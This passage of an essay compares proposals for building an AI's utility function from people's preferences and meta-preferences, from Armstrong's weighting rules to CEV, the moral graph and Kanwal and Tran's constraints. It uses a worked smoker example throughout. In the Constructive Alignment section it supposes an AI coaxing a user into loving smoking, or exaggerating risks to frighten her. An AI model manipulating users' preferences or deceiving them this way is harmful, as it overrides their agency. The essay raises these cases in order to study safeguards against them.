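Armstrong says this procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. People's preferences are incomplete, contradictory, and sensitive to how a question is phrased, so people have no complete utility function to discover. Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, would say that a correct one exists anyway. Armstrong replies that none of their theories provides an effective method for finding it, and that it would be dangerous to build a powerful AI on the assumption that such a method will be found.

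He wants a utility function, even though people don't have one, because he expects utility functions to be more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself. He also expects human preferences to settle in the near future, and would rather design a stable combination of them than let an unstable one drift until it stops.

If the function is a construction, a system cannot check it against the smoker's real utility function and needs another test. Armstrong proposes adequacy in his 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. He asks that the result not be disastrous by the person's current values, and that any strong value or meta-value have a strong influence unless her other values point firmly the other way. These conditions rule out many results but still allow several ways of handling her smoking.

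### Weights, endorsements and the floor at zero

The 2018 rule works with statements that a person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The system gives each statement *v* a weight *w(v)*, which Armstrong puts on a scale from 0 to 100. It also estimates how far each statement endorses or disowns the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Write *e(v′, v)* for the endorsement that *v′* gives to *v*. The system puts the statements in some order, goes through them one at a time, and calculates an adjusted weight *W* for each:

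*W(v) = max(0, w(v) + the sum of e(v′, v) × W(v′) over every v′ earlier in the order)*

The system puts the statements in an order and adjusts their weights one at a time. Each statement starts with its own weight, which rises if the person endorses it in earlier statements and falls if they disown it. The influence of each earlier statement depends on its own adjusted weight, so a meta-preference that the person disowns has less effect. A statement never counts as an endorsement of itself. The system repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results.

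The maximum in the formula stops any weight from falling below zero. Without it, strong disapproval would turn a liking into an aversion. Suppose the craving has a weight of 0.8, and the wish to be rid of it has a weight of 1 and an endorsement of −0.9. (Dividing Armstrong's weights by 100 changes nothing.) The sum is 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.1, which the maximum raises to 0. A system that used −0.1 would treat each cigarette as slightly bad in itself, apart from any harm to her lungs, although she only wanted the craving not to count.

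The floor also keeps the weight of a meta-preference from falling below zero. Without it, a smoker's rejection of an anti-smoking meta-preference could make that weight negative. Multiplying the meta-preference's negative endorsement of smoking by a negative weight would give a positive number, so the system would count the rejection as a reason to smoke.

Kaj Sotala, a reader of the post, was puzzled that something a person had judged negatively could get a weight of zero rather than a negative weight. Armstrong replied that he wanted to distinguish three attitudes: "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". Someone who wants to be fat endorses the opposite of thinness, while someone who doesn't want to care about their weight rejects the goal of thinness without replacing it.

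A smoker might disown her craving for cigarettes, or she might endorse not smoking as a goal. If she disowns the craving, her attitude can at most reduce the value of smoking to zero, and the system would then be indifferent to her smoking a harmless cigarette. If she endorses not smoking as a goal, perhaps for religious reasons, the system would pursue that goal and try to keep even a harmless cigarette away from her. "I wish I didn't want this" expresses the first attitude, but people often say it when they have the second.

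### The smoker under three rules

In an invented example, a smoker's preference for smoking has a weight of 0.8, her preference for health has a weight of 0.5, and her wish to be rid of her craving has a weight of 0.6. The wish has an endorsement of −0.9 towards smoking and does not affect the weight of health.

Under strict precedence, the rule in the early post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, smoking gets 0 because she disowns the craving, and health wins.

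The 2019 agenda combines the meta-preferences first and then uses them to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. It has no formula for this step, but the 2018 formula gives smoking a weight of 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.26. Health still outweighs smoking, which keeps about a third of its original weight.

The 2018 rule averages over all orders. Three statements have six possible orders. In three of them, the wish comes before smoking, and smoking gets 0.26. In the other three, smoking comes before the wish, so it keeps its full 0.8. The average is 0.53, which puts smoking narrowly ahead of health, so a system that had to choose between them would buy the cigarettes.

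A weaker wish makes a difference under two of the rules. With a weight of 0.2, the top-down calculation is 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62, and smoking wins there too.

| Rule | Smoking, if the wish has weight 0.6 | Smoking, if the wish has weight 0.2 | Health (0.5) wins if the wish has a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict precedence | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Top-down adjustment | 0.26 | 0.62 | above 0.33 |
| Average over all orders | 0.53 | 0.71 | above 0.67 |

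Averaging also limits the effect of a single meta-preference. Her desire to smoke comes before the wish in half of the orders, so it can lose at most half of its weight, however much she hates her craving. If her concern for health had started at 0.3, even the strongest wish could not have made it outweigh her desire to smoke.

The result also depends on how the system counts statements. If it listed "I wish I didn't crave cigarettes" and "I want to be a non-smoker" separately, each with a weight of 0.6 and an endorsement of −0.9, the average for smoking would fall to about 0.35 and the preference for health would outweigh it. The agenda groups similar preferences, which should prevent this double counting, but someone must decide which statements are similar enough to group.

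All of these verdicts are for a choice between smoking freely and quitting. Suppose the smoker could instead have one cigarette after dinner, which would give her 60% of what she gets from smoking and preserve 80% of what she wants for her health. With smoking weighted at 0.53 and health at 0.5, this option scores 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.72, which beats both smoking freely and quitting. With smoking weighted at 0.26, it scores about 0.56 and still beats quitting, which scores 0.5. Under strict precedence, it scores 0.4, so the system chooses quitting. When a good compromise exists, the two rules that adjust weights can agree on it, even though they disagree when the only options are smoking freely and quitting.

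Armstrong prefers reducing a preference's weight to deleting it because he thinks most AI catastrophes would involve utility functions that are too simple. He argues that a weak preference will make little difference to most decisions. One reader replied that a preference with a tiny weight could still dominate if the system could satisfy it to an enormous degree. Armstrong agreed that avoiding simplicity is necessary but not sufficient. The craving's remaining weight of 0.26 is therefore harmless only if its score has an upper limit, as it does after normalisation.

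### Weights taken from the future

The 2018 post also replaces a person's present weights with predicted ones, because people have no opinion yet on many questions, and the opinion they form may depend on how they first hear about the subject. In Armstrong's example, a person will turn against liposuction if they first hear that lazy people use it to cheat, but not if they first hear that efficient people use it to optimise.

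Armstrong proposes that the system consider possible futures in which the person does form a view and the AI does not unduly influence her. In each future, the system averages the weight over time, counting later days slightly less. Armstrong suggests a factor of 0.999 per day, so a weight 1,000 days from now counts about 37% as much as today's. The system then averages across the futures, weighting each by its probability. Armstrong calls the choice of futures vital and says he has not finished defining it.

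This step could undo the smoker's wish. Armstrong describes someone who is determined to slim but will find it unpleasant, give up and come to accept her foibles. The predicted weight of her desire to be slim is therefore low, at least in futures where people can't control how their values change. If the smoker has a 30% chance of keeping her wish at 0.6 and a 70% chance of making peace with smoking, which reduces the wish to 0.1, the same reasoning gives her wish a predicted weight of 0.25. If the other weights stay the same, the top-down rule now gives smoking a weight of 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.58, so smoking outweighs health.

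The smoker's craving would win partly because she would probably fail to overcome it. Armstrong presents the slimming case as moral learning, which it would be for some people, who find that being thin was not worth the misery. But a smoker who gives up trying to quit has not necessarily learned anything about the value of smoking. A system that follows this step needs to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who gave up, which the averaging does not do.

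### Letting the person choose the rule

In the calculations above, the smoker has the same craving, concern for health and wish under each rule. Whether she gets cigarettes depends on how these are combined, which she didn't choose. She may have no opinion on whether a meta-preference should act before or after the preferences it concerns. The proposal was supposed to spare programmers from deciding what counts as a bias, but they still decide how much weight to give her judgment that something is one.

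Armstrong responds by applying people's meta-preferences to the procedure too. In the 2018 post, they can count for or against whole methods of combining values. The system works out how much support each method has, runs them all, and adds up the results, weighted by that support. If the smoker supported strict precedence and averaging equally, smoking would get 0 + 0.53 and health 0.5 + 0.5, so health would win by 1 to 0.53.

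The post still needs a rule to calculate how much support each method has, and it uses its original one. The agenda likewise always starts with a default method, which certain meta-preferences can then modify. These meta-preferences may concern how the synthesis proceeds, such as "simple preferences should get extra weight", but not its result, such as "the final utility function should be simple".

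Armstrong doubts that many people have strong intuitions about such methods, and he would bet that most who do are trying to benefit a particular first-order value. The smoker might favour strict precedence because it gets rid of her craving. Her support would then express the same wish to be free of the craving, and counting that support separately would give the wish extra influence.

For people with no view, the default applies, so designers have to defend it on other grounds. Armstrong acknowledges that designers may be unable to avoid overriding people with their own judgement, and asks them to be aware of it when they do. When a commenter on his 2019 post *A theory of human values* objected that the scheme relies on each person's own meta-preferences, and that many people's seem terrible, Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the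 meta-preferences. That may be sensible, but it means someone else is deciding that a person's meta-preferences are bad.

### Revising a ranking without weights

Some of this trouble comes from relying on numerical weights. Few smokers could say whether their wish has a weight of 0.2 or 0.6, and the top-down rule gives opposite verdicts for the two. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) offer a method that uses only rankings. They apply to preferences the AGM theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which describes how to accept a new belief while giving up as few old ones as possible. They start with a person's existing ranking and a new preference from an authoritative source, and their examples of conflicts between the two include Frankfurt's second-order volitions and Jeffrey's work.

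Their illustration has three items. The person ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, and so by implication 1 above 3. The new preference puts 3 above 1. Adding it to the old ranking produces a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The method must accept the new preference, so at least one of the two original comparisons has to go:

- If the person cares more about ranking 1 above 2, she keeps that comparison, and the new order is 3, 1, 2.
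- If she cares more about ranking 2 above 3, the new order is 2, 3, 1.
- If she cares equally about both, she gives up both, and only the preference for 3 over 1 remains.

Suppose a smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing. She currently prefers a cigarette to gum and gum to nothing, but wants to prefer nothing to a cigarette. If she keeps her preference for a cigarette over gum, gum ranks last, and a system should buy her neither. If she keeps her preference for gum over nothing, gum ranks first, and the system should buy her gum. If she doesn't mind which of these two preferences she keeps, the system should not buy her a cigarette but has no guidance about gum.

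With longer rankings, the method first keeps every comparison that is not part of a conflict. It then goes through the rest from most to least important, adding only those that would not create a cycle. It keeps or drops comparisons of equal importance together, so it drops both of the indifferent smoker's, although dropping either one would have broken the cycle.

Haret and Wallner prove that any revision method that meets their conditions behaves as if it followed a ranking of the person's comparisons. A system could therefore learn something about a person's priorities from how she has changed her preferences before. For example, if a smoker who gives up cigarettes turns to gum, an observer can infer that she cared more about preferring gum to nothing than about preferring cigarettes to gum.

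The method is less help in deciding whether she should change them. It assumes that the new preference has authority, so a passing wish to quit reverses her ranking as completely as a lifelong one. In this it resembles strict precedence, although it overturns particular comparisons and leaves the rest of her ranking alone. Haret and Wallner say they aim only to ensure that the choice is coherent, not to dictate the right one. It is also somewhat unclear whether the method can handle repeated revisions, because it starts from a complete ranking and may return an incomplete one. A smoker who goes back and forth about quitting for ten years would need many revisions.

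Cycles can arise without any second-order preference. Armstrong's follow-up post *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Because the coast is a loop, this implies that each city is nicer than itself. His procedure must turn such preferences into a utility function too, so it needs a way to break these cycles.

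### Criticism and tests

Charlie Steiner replied to the agenda in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He liked it more than most proposals of its kind but thought too many of its parts were designed by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years specifying features for computers to look for, and then much larger models with hardly any hand-specified features did better. Steiner suspected that value learning would go the same way, and that some of Armstrong's categories and steps should be left for a large model to learn.

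Steiner also thought much of the agenda's difficulty was hidden in its early steps. To extract a partial preference, a system must know which mental model the person was using, and that may already require most of what it takes to understand people. He thought training a model to predict human behaviour would not be enough, because training would push a sufficiently powerful predictor to describe people at a lower level than the one at which they have values. A commenter replied that machine learning needs better generalisation in any case, and that a system could ask people about the cases where its hypotheses conflict. Steiner answered that people can't reliably say what they value, even when prompted.

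Steiner's complaint about meta-preferences is more serious for the rules above. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a system acted on them, so he trusted the result less with each extra layer of such reasoning. Someone might sincerely say that all her values should follow from one simple principle, and strict precedence would then delete nearly everything she cares about. Adjusting weights limits the damage, because strong first-order preferences can survive a foolish remark. The smoker's wish is also a much safer input than a general theory of how to combine values. Steiner's objection is therefore strongest against letting people choose the procedure, which was Armstrong's answer to the charge that the designer chooses it for them.

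Even the smoker's simple wish to quit may not correspond to a single number. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists three things that wanting to quit could mean. The smoker might take a pill that stopped her from smoking. She might have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or, if someone were training a superhuman AI, she might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner sees a shared pattern in these but no common essence.

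The endorsement of −0.9 could measure any of them, and they can differ. A smoker might gladly take the pill but object to an AI that ignored her requests for cigarettes in the meantime. Her endorsement of the craving might be −0.9 when measured by the question about the pill, but only −0.1 when measured by the question about the code. With the wish at 0.6, the top-down rule leaves smoking at 0.26 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. The question about the code seems more relevant because the rule adjusts what the AI counts as her preference, but few people have had reason to consider it.

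Armstrong took the procedure furthest in *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies it to a robot that sorts two kinds of objects, rubes and bleggs. The robot has a jumble of preferences about how to classify the objects and where to put them, down to which spot on the floor is better, along with some meta-preferences. Armstrong groups similar comparisons and combines them into a utility function. The exercise shows that someone can carry out the steps on a small example, and it suggested to Armstrong a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. But he wrote the robot's preferences himself, so it does not test whether a system could find such preferences in a person or measure their weights.

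By 2022, Stuart Armstrong was working on how an AI should extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). This problem had already come up in the agenda with preferences for "natural" products, which become hard to interpret once technology changes what people can make. No one appears to have applied the whole synthesis to a real person's preferences, or to have compared the three rules by asking people which result they would accept.

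## Proposals that ask what people would endorse after reflection

Armstrong limited his procedure to what the smoker thinks of her craving now, or would think after one short question. Other proposals use what she would endorse after a longer process, ranging from an imagined course of self-improvement to an interview with a chatbot. She might be talked into something along the way, but the rationale for accepting that risk is that people's present opinions of their own desires may be ignorant or hasty.

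### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving a superintelligent AI the goal of working out what humanity would want under better conditions and acting on that.

Yudkowsky uses "volition" for a sense of wanting that can differ from what a person decides. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. His volition is box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

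Yudkowsky defines our volition as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. To find it, the AI would start with a detailed model of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and everything else it knows. It would then extrapolate what each person would want under those conditions and look for wishes on which the extrapolated people strongly agree.

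The clauses about knowledge and speed of thought mostly correct how people pursue what they already want. Fred would choose the other box if he knew where the diamond was, but he wants a diamond either way. In Yudkowsky's example of faster thinking, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler plan after another week's thought. Learning more can also change people's goals, but neither clause mentions what people think of their own desires.

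The clause about the people we wished we were depends on what people think of their own desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth, but the AI predicts that Fred would still wish to be free of hatred if he learned this, and that the wish would grow stronger over the years. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

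Fred could learn every fact about Steve and still hate him, so the AI can justify modelling Fred without his hatred only if Fred has a second-order desire to be rid of it. Before relying on that desire, the AI checks whether it depends on a false belief.

The AI would model the smoker without the craving she disowns and work out what that version of her would want. Armstrong's rules reduce the weight of the craving and leave her unrelated preferences alone. The two approaches could give quite different results if the craving has shaped the rest of her life. Without it, she might lose interest in the friends she smokes with, and the AI would have to count that loss of interest as part of her volition.

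Another clause is closer to Armstrong's rule. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, so it asks whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before asking what he wants done.

Both clauses rely on people wishing to be better than they are. If Fred despised his own mercy and wished he avenged every insult, making him more the person he wished he were would make him more dangerous. To protect against this, Yudkowsky has the AI also model how people would influence one another as they matured, which he expects to encourage niceness, and look for agreement among them. Strong, settled opposition from 10% of humanity might defeat a weak, confused preference held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority.

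Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to notice when an extrapolation was unreliable. "Spread" means the extrapolation could come out several ways. "Muddle" means the person contradicts herself, like a smoker who would be angry with herself for having a cigarette and angry at not getting one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He thought all three should weaken the AI's case for causing something more than its case for preventing something. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Before he finished the essay, he demoted his rules about agreement and influence because he feared they would make the AI's first design too hard to replace.

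The programmers write that first design mainly to ask what humanity would prefer to replace it with, which might not be an AI. Yudkowsky therefore thought they didn't have to get everything right, but he granted that they needed a procedure good enough for asking that question. How much their choice matters depends on whether different reasonable starting points lead to the same answer.

Yudkowsky did not recommend that people use extrapolation to help their friends. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He also imagined that a world run this way would have a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone, so the smoker might well keep buying her own cigarettes.

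### Which idealised self to consult

Suppose an AI could simulate the smoker going through any amount of reading, conversation and experience. One version of her spends a month on a lung ward and then reads novelists on the pleasures of tobacco. Another reads the novelists first, makes friends who love the same books, and visits the ward a year later. Both end up with the same information, but one may never want another cigarette while the other decides the pleasure is worth the risk. Critics of theories that define value by an idealised self argue that nothing makes either version the authority on what she should want.

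A designer could try to choose between the two versions without consulting her, but full information can't settle the choice because both versions have it. Also requiring calm, empathy or a vivid imagination would bring back the problem that Franklin and colleagues raised, that such conditions are themselves somebody's meta-preferences.

The smoker may be as torn about which procedure to trust as she is about cigarettes. If she has a firm opinion, treating it as final assumes that she can't be wrong about how to correct her mistakes, even though she can be wrong about everything else. The designer might instead ask an idealised version of her to choose the procedure, but would first have to choose a way to idealise her. Her approval afterwards wouldn't be enough to justify that choice, since successful brainwashing would also produce approval.

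The best reply is to look for agreement among her possible selves instead of a single privileged one. They may disagree about whether to smoke and still agree that she shouldn't spend the rent on cigarettes or light one beside a newborn. When nearly all of them agree, she has a good reason to listen, even if none of them has final authority. Yudkowsky's "spread" is compatible with this, since he wanted the AI to keep options open where people's futures diverge.

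This reply treats the idealised selves as advisers, whose agreement is evidence about what is good for her. Many defenders of idealisation want a stronger claim, that the idealised self's attitudes determine what is good for her. The reply also helps least with the decision she cares about, since her possible selves may well disagree about quitting. Someone still has to decide which versions are plausible enough to consult. The reply is still useful because it gives a system a reason to avoid options that almost all of those versions would reject.

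### The moral graph

No one can compute what people would want after reflection, but researchers can interview them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) develops a process for collecting people's values and asking which ones are wiser.

The method begins with a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle disobedient children. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in answering it to produce a "values card". The cards exclude slogans such as "pro-choice" and single words such as "freedom", because these give a model little guidance. A value here is a criterion that people use to make choices and care about for more than instrumental reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only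 the intimacy counts as a value.

The definition comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose 1977 work on agency started from Frankfurt's second-order desires. Taylor was interested in how people judge their options to be noble or base, not just how much they want them.

One of the trial questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants thought a good answer would encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Others wanted it to help her find wiser, more experienced people. Criteria like these are a better guide to how a chatbot should reply than a participant's position on abortion is.

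Participants then compare pairs of cards for a particular context. If someone judges card 2 wiser than card 1 for advising this girl, the system records an edge from card 1 to card 2, labelled with the context. Together, these edges form the moral graph. A model answering a similar question would use the values that rank highest for that context.

Suppose, for example, that 300 participants hold value A, 150 hold B and 50 hold C. Most of the people who hold A judge B to be wiser, and most of those who hold B judge C to be wiser. A vote for the most common value would choose A, but the edges lead to C. Real participants can disagree about which of two values is wiser, or their judgements can form a cycle, and the result would then depend on the rule for weighing the edges.

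Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although no one had told the system whom to treat as an expert. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

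These figures are impressive for questions about abortion. They show that people liked the process and accepted its result, but not that the top values were wiser. They also don't show that people would like the answers of a model trained on the graph, because Klingefjord and colleagues left the training for future work. The researchers chose the definition of a value and the form of the comparison, and the participants supplied the content.

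A "wiser than" judgement resembles a second-order desire in that a participant who ranks another value above her own is criticising a standard she has been using. But the edge records only which value she thinks suits a context, not whether she wants to lose the value she ranked lower. The graph also combines many people's judgements. A chatbot could use it to decide how to talk to smokers in general, but would still have to find out whether a particular smoker disowns her craving.

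### Values and norms instead of preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later co-wrote with others, applies a similar view of values to institutions as well as AI systems. It describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures in a recommender system, daily active users at the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue in the market. Aligning the recommender with its operator would not correct this. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which have enough structure to distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad and to represent why someone holds a value.

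*Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises meta-preferences directly. A preference ordering ranks options but contains no information about which rankings come from addiction or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under bad conditions, or by adding preferences about preferences. According to the paper, all such fixes depend on normative judgements from outside the preference framework.

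The criticism is partly right. The smoker's wish to lose her craving is a fact about her, which a system could record without any theory of human flourishing. A designer makes an outside judgement by deciding that the wish should overrule the craving. But thick models need judgements of the same kind. The paper compares these models to a grammar, which constrains what can count as a value without telling people which values to have. If the grammar excludes addictions, it rules out the smoker's craving regardless of what she thinks of it. It also rules out the craving of Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to have it.

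Recording people's reasons is the more promising part of the proposal. A weight of 0.6 on the smoker's wish to quit doesn't show whether she fears for her lungs or hates depending on anything. Armstrong recognised that meta-preferences can be conditional on such reasons, but someone has to think to ask about the reasons. The paper describes thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

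*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, also rejects preferences as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, summarise its alternative as alignment with normative standards that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate. This is a considerable change of target for Franklin and Ashton, who had earlier written with Armstrong about the importance of meta-preferences.

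In the case of smoking, smokers, their families, doctors and technology companies would negotiate a standard for how an assistant should treat someone who is trying to quit. They might agree that if she asks on Sunday to be refused cigarettes on Monday, the assistant should honour the request. Her second-order desire would then count because of the agreed standard, not because it has any authority of its own over her craving. The negotiation also needs rules, including rules about who takes part. Kazeev and Phan object that if the parties hold bad values, the procedure may lead to a standard that reflects those values.

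### Meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do

An AI that talks to the smoker every day may change what she wants. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran make this the central problem in *Constructive Alignment*. They represent a person by a preference state, θ, and a belief state. The preference state has layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Both states change over time, partly in response to what the AI does and how its interface presents the options. A trajectory, τ, is the whole history of the person, the AI and the world over some period.

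Kanwal and Tran's system estimates how well the person's life goes over a trajectory and tries to improve it. It may use only policies, or rules for choosing actions, that satisfy certain limits, which they call meta-preferences. These meta-preferences rule out any policy that violates them, however good its other results, whereas a meta-preference in Armstrong's formula changes the weight of another preference.

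One limit requires reflective endorsement:

*D(τ; θ_T) < ε*

Here θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of the period, and D measures how dissatisfied she would be looking back from that state. D is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The designer will tolerate dissatisfaction up to ε.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can treat the smoker in three ways.

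| Policy | Estimated well-being | Her dissatisfaction at the end | Total change in her preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her supplied | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Help her quit | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Coax her into loving smoking | 9 | 0 | 7 |

Setting the coaxing aside for now, if the system subtracted 0.4 from well-being for each point of dissatisfaction, keeping her supplied with cigarettes would score 6.0 and helping her quit would score 5.6, so it would keep buying them. If it instead capped dissatisfaction at 2, it couldn't keep her supplied and would help her quit.

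Coaxing her into loving smoking satisfies that limit and has the highest estimated well-being, so a system with only this constraint would choose it. She ends up approving of everything that happened because the system made her into someone who would. Kanwal and Tran note that people often come to value an option more simply because they chose it, so the risk doesn't require an unusually manipulative machine.

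Their main answer is a separate limit on influence. The system compares her expected preferences under a policy with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The designer caps both the difference at each moment and the total difference over the whole period. In the example, a cap of 5 on the total rules out coaxing but still allows the system to help her quit.

A cap of 3 would also rule out helping her quit, which would leave no policy. If she would have kept smoking without the AI, helping her quit counts as influence, just as coaxing does. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, and they give addiction as an example. They allow other baselines, but choosing one for the smoker means deciding what ought to happen to her craving.

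Because the measure compares expected preferences, it can also miss changes that cancel out on average. A policy might have an even chance of making her adore cigarettes or loathe them. If the two changes are equal and opposite, her average preference stays the same, and the system might detect no influence.

The remaining constraints help to different degrees. "Inner coherence" limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, but the system could satisfy it by coaxing her into loving smoking at every level. "Epistemic integrity" forbids policies that are expected to increase the factual errors behind her preferences. It would stop the system from playing down the risk of cancer, though perhaps not from repeatedly recommending charming films in which everybody smokes. Under "empowerment under uncertainty", the system should preserve her ability to shape her own future when it is unsure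 what she wants. This counts against deepening an addiction, but Kanwal and Tran don't make it a formal limit like the others.

The constraint on endorsement also depends on when the period ends. On her third day without nicotine, the smoker may regret accepting help, but a year later be grateful. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed end point for simplicity and mention judging over a longer window as an alternative.

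A much stricter test, from earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward function under consideration. Coaxing fails if these include the smoker's present wish to quit, but helping her quit also fails if they include her craving. Kanwal and Tran reject the test because inaction always passes and would often be the only policy that does.

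They chose the five constraints themselves and say that other sets are possible. Their use of "meta-preference" therefore differs from Armstrong's, because the limits come from the designer and apply whether or not the user shares them. The smoker's own second-order desires belong to the identity layer of her preference state. If she asked a system to make her hate cigarettes by Friday, she would be expressing a meta-preference in the ordinary sense, but the cap on influence could stop the system from acting on it.

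### A floor that does not depend on endorsement

Kazeev and Phan want some of an AI's goals to stay fixed regardless of what people prefer. They argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target because widely held preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They instead propose a "floor" that makes competence the objective and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness the constraints. Evaluators can check a system's accuracy against reality, its competence against outcomes, and its honesty against the probabilities in its own model. They can check lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and impersonally. Above the floor, systems can adapt to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements about values.

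The paper describes the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. For example, users say they value honesty, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate a model's answers. This description resembles a second-order theory, in which people disown their taste for flattery and the AI therefore doesn't cater to it, except that Kazeev and Phan don't ask any individual what she disowns. They chose the floor themselves, pointing to goals that AI developers already train for.

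They also defend the floor without appealing to people's aspirations. They argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules are preconditions for success at almost any set of goals. If that is right, the floor would be justified even if people sincerely aspired to be flattered.

Their comparison with Yudkowsky's proposal makes the omission clearer. They point out that his clauses about knowing more and thinking faster already imply accuracy and competence, so half of the floor spells out part of his proposal. They leave out his clause about the people we wished we were, which is where an individual's second-order desires would come in.

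The floor does limit what a system could say to the smoker. It couldn't tell her that cigarettes are safe. It also couldn't exaggerate the danger to frighten her into quitting, even if she would be grateful afterwards. A proposal based only on later endorsement might allow that lie, and Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint so that good results can't justify deception.

An assistant would need something other than the floor to decide whether to buy the smoker her cigarettes. The floor measures competence against the user's goal, and Kazeev and Phan treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off between values. The smoker craves cigarettes and also wants to be rid of the craving, and an assistant could be accurate, honest and lawful while serving either goal.

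## Where the chain of higher levels stops

A smoker who wishes she could lose her craving may also have doubts about the wish. Perhaps she picked it up from a disapproving aunt, and would rather not be someone who polices her own pleasures. If her craving needs her approval before it counts as hers, the wish seems to need it too, and so does whatever opinion she forms of the wish. This is a regress, and it threatens Frankfurt's account of what makes a desire a person's own:

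1. A desire speaks for a person only if she endorses it through a higher-order desire.
2. A higher-order desire can give another desire this standing only if it speaks for her itself.
3. So every endorsing desire needs another above it, and no finite stack of desires ever speaks for anyone.

A theorist can respond to the regress of higher-order desires by stopping at some level and explaining why the desire there needs no endorsement. She can also accept that the series never ends, or let the endorsements run in a circle, so that a person's desires support one another. Watson instead denied that a desire's standing comes from a higher-order desire.

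Peeters calls the endless series "volitional infinitism", by analogy with Peter Klein's view that the reasons for a belief may go on without end. He rejects it because someone who kept forming desires at higher levels would lose her sense of what she wants. That is a good objection to actually forming those desires, but an infinitist could reply that the smoker only has to be able to endorse her wish at each level if someone asks.

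### Frankfurt's successive answers

Frankfurt preferred to stop the chain and saw real danger in continuing it. In 1971, he wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed one of a higher order. A person whose second-order desires conflict may end up with no second-order volition. She may then be unable to act, or her desires may move her to act without her participation.

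In Frankfurt's example, a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The chain of higher-order desires can stop there. If a friend asks whether he wants to want this, he can say that the question doesn't arise. Frankfurt says the man's commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. He thought it relatively unimportant whether this means that the man implicitly has an endless series of confirming desires, or that questions about higher orders lose their point. The difference would matter for a system that interviews people about their desires, because if the questions have no point, the answers it collects about higher levels may be inventions.

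Decisiveness is an arbitrary stopping point, as Watson complained, and a poor guide to whether someone has finished thinking. A smoker may declare that she wants to quit and refuse to discuss it because the subject frightens her.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his earlier wording was "terribly obscure" but denied that stopping was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can keep rechecking the result, but she may reasonably stop when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict or doubt about a second-order desire can make it fully her own by deciding on it.

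This gives the smoker a reason to stop checking, which the 1971 answer did not. But a sum has a correct answer, and repeated checks are evidence of it, whereas it is less clear what the smoker's wish is supposed to match. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that she only has to decide that more checking isn't warranted, even if she hasn't judged that no conflict will turn up. But if that decision is sound because of her reasons for it, the authority comes from her judgement, as Watson thought.

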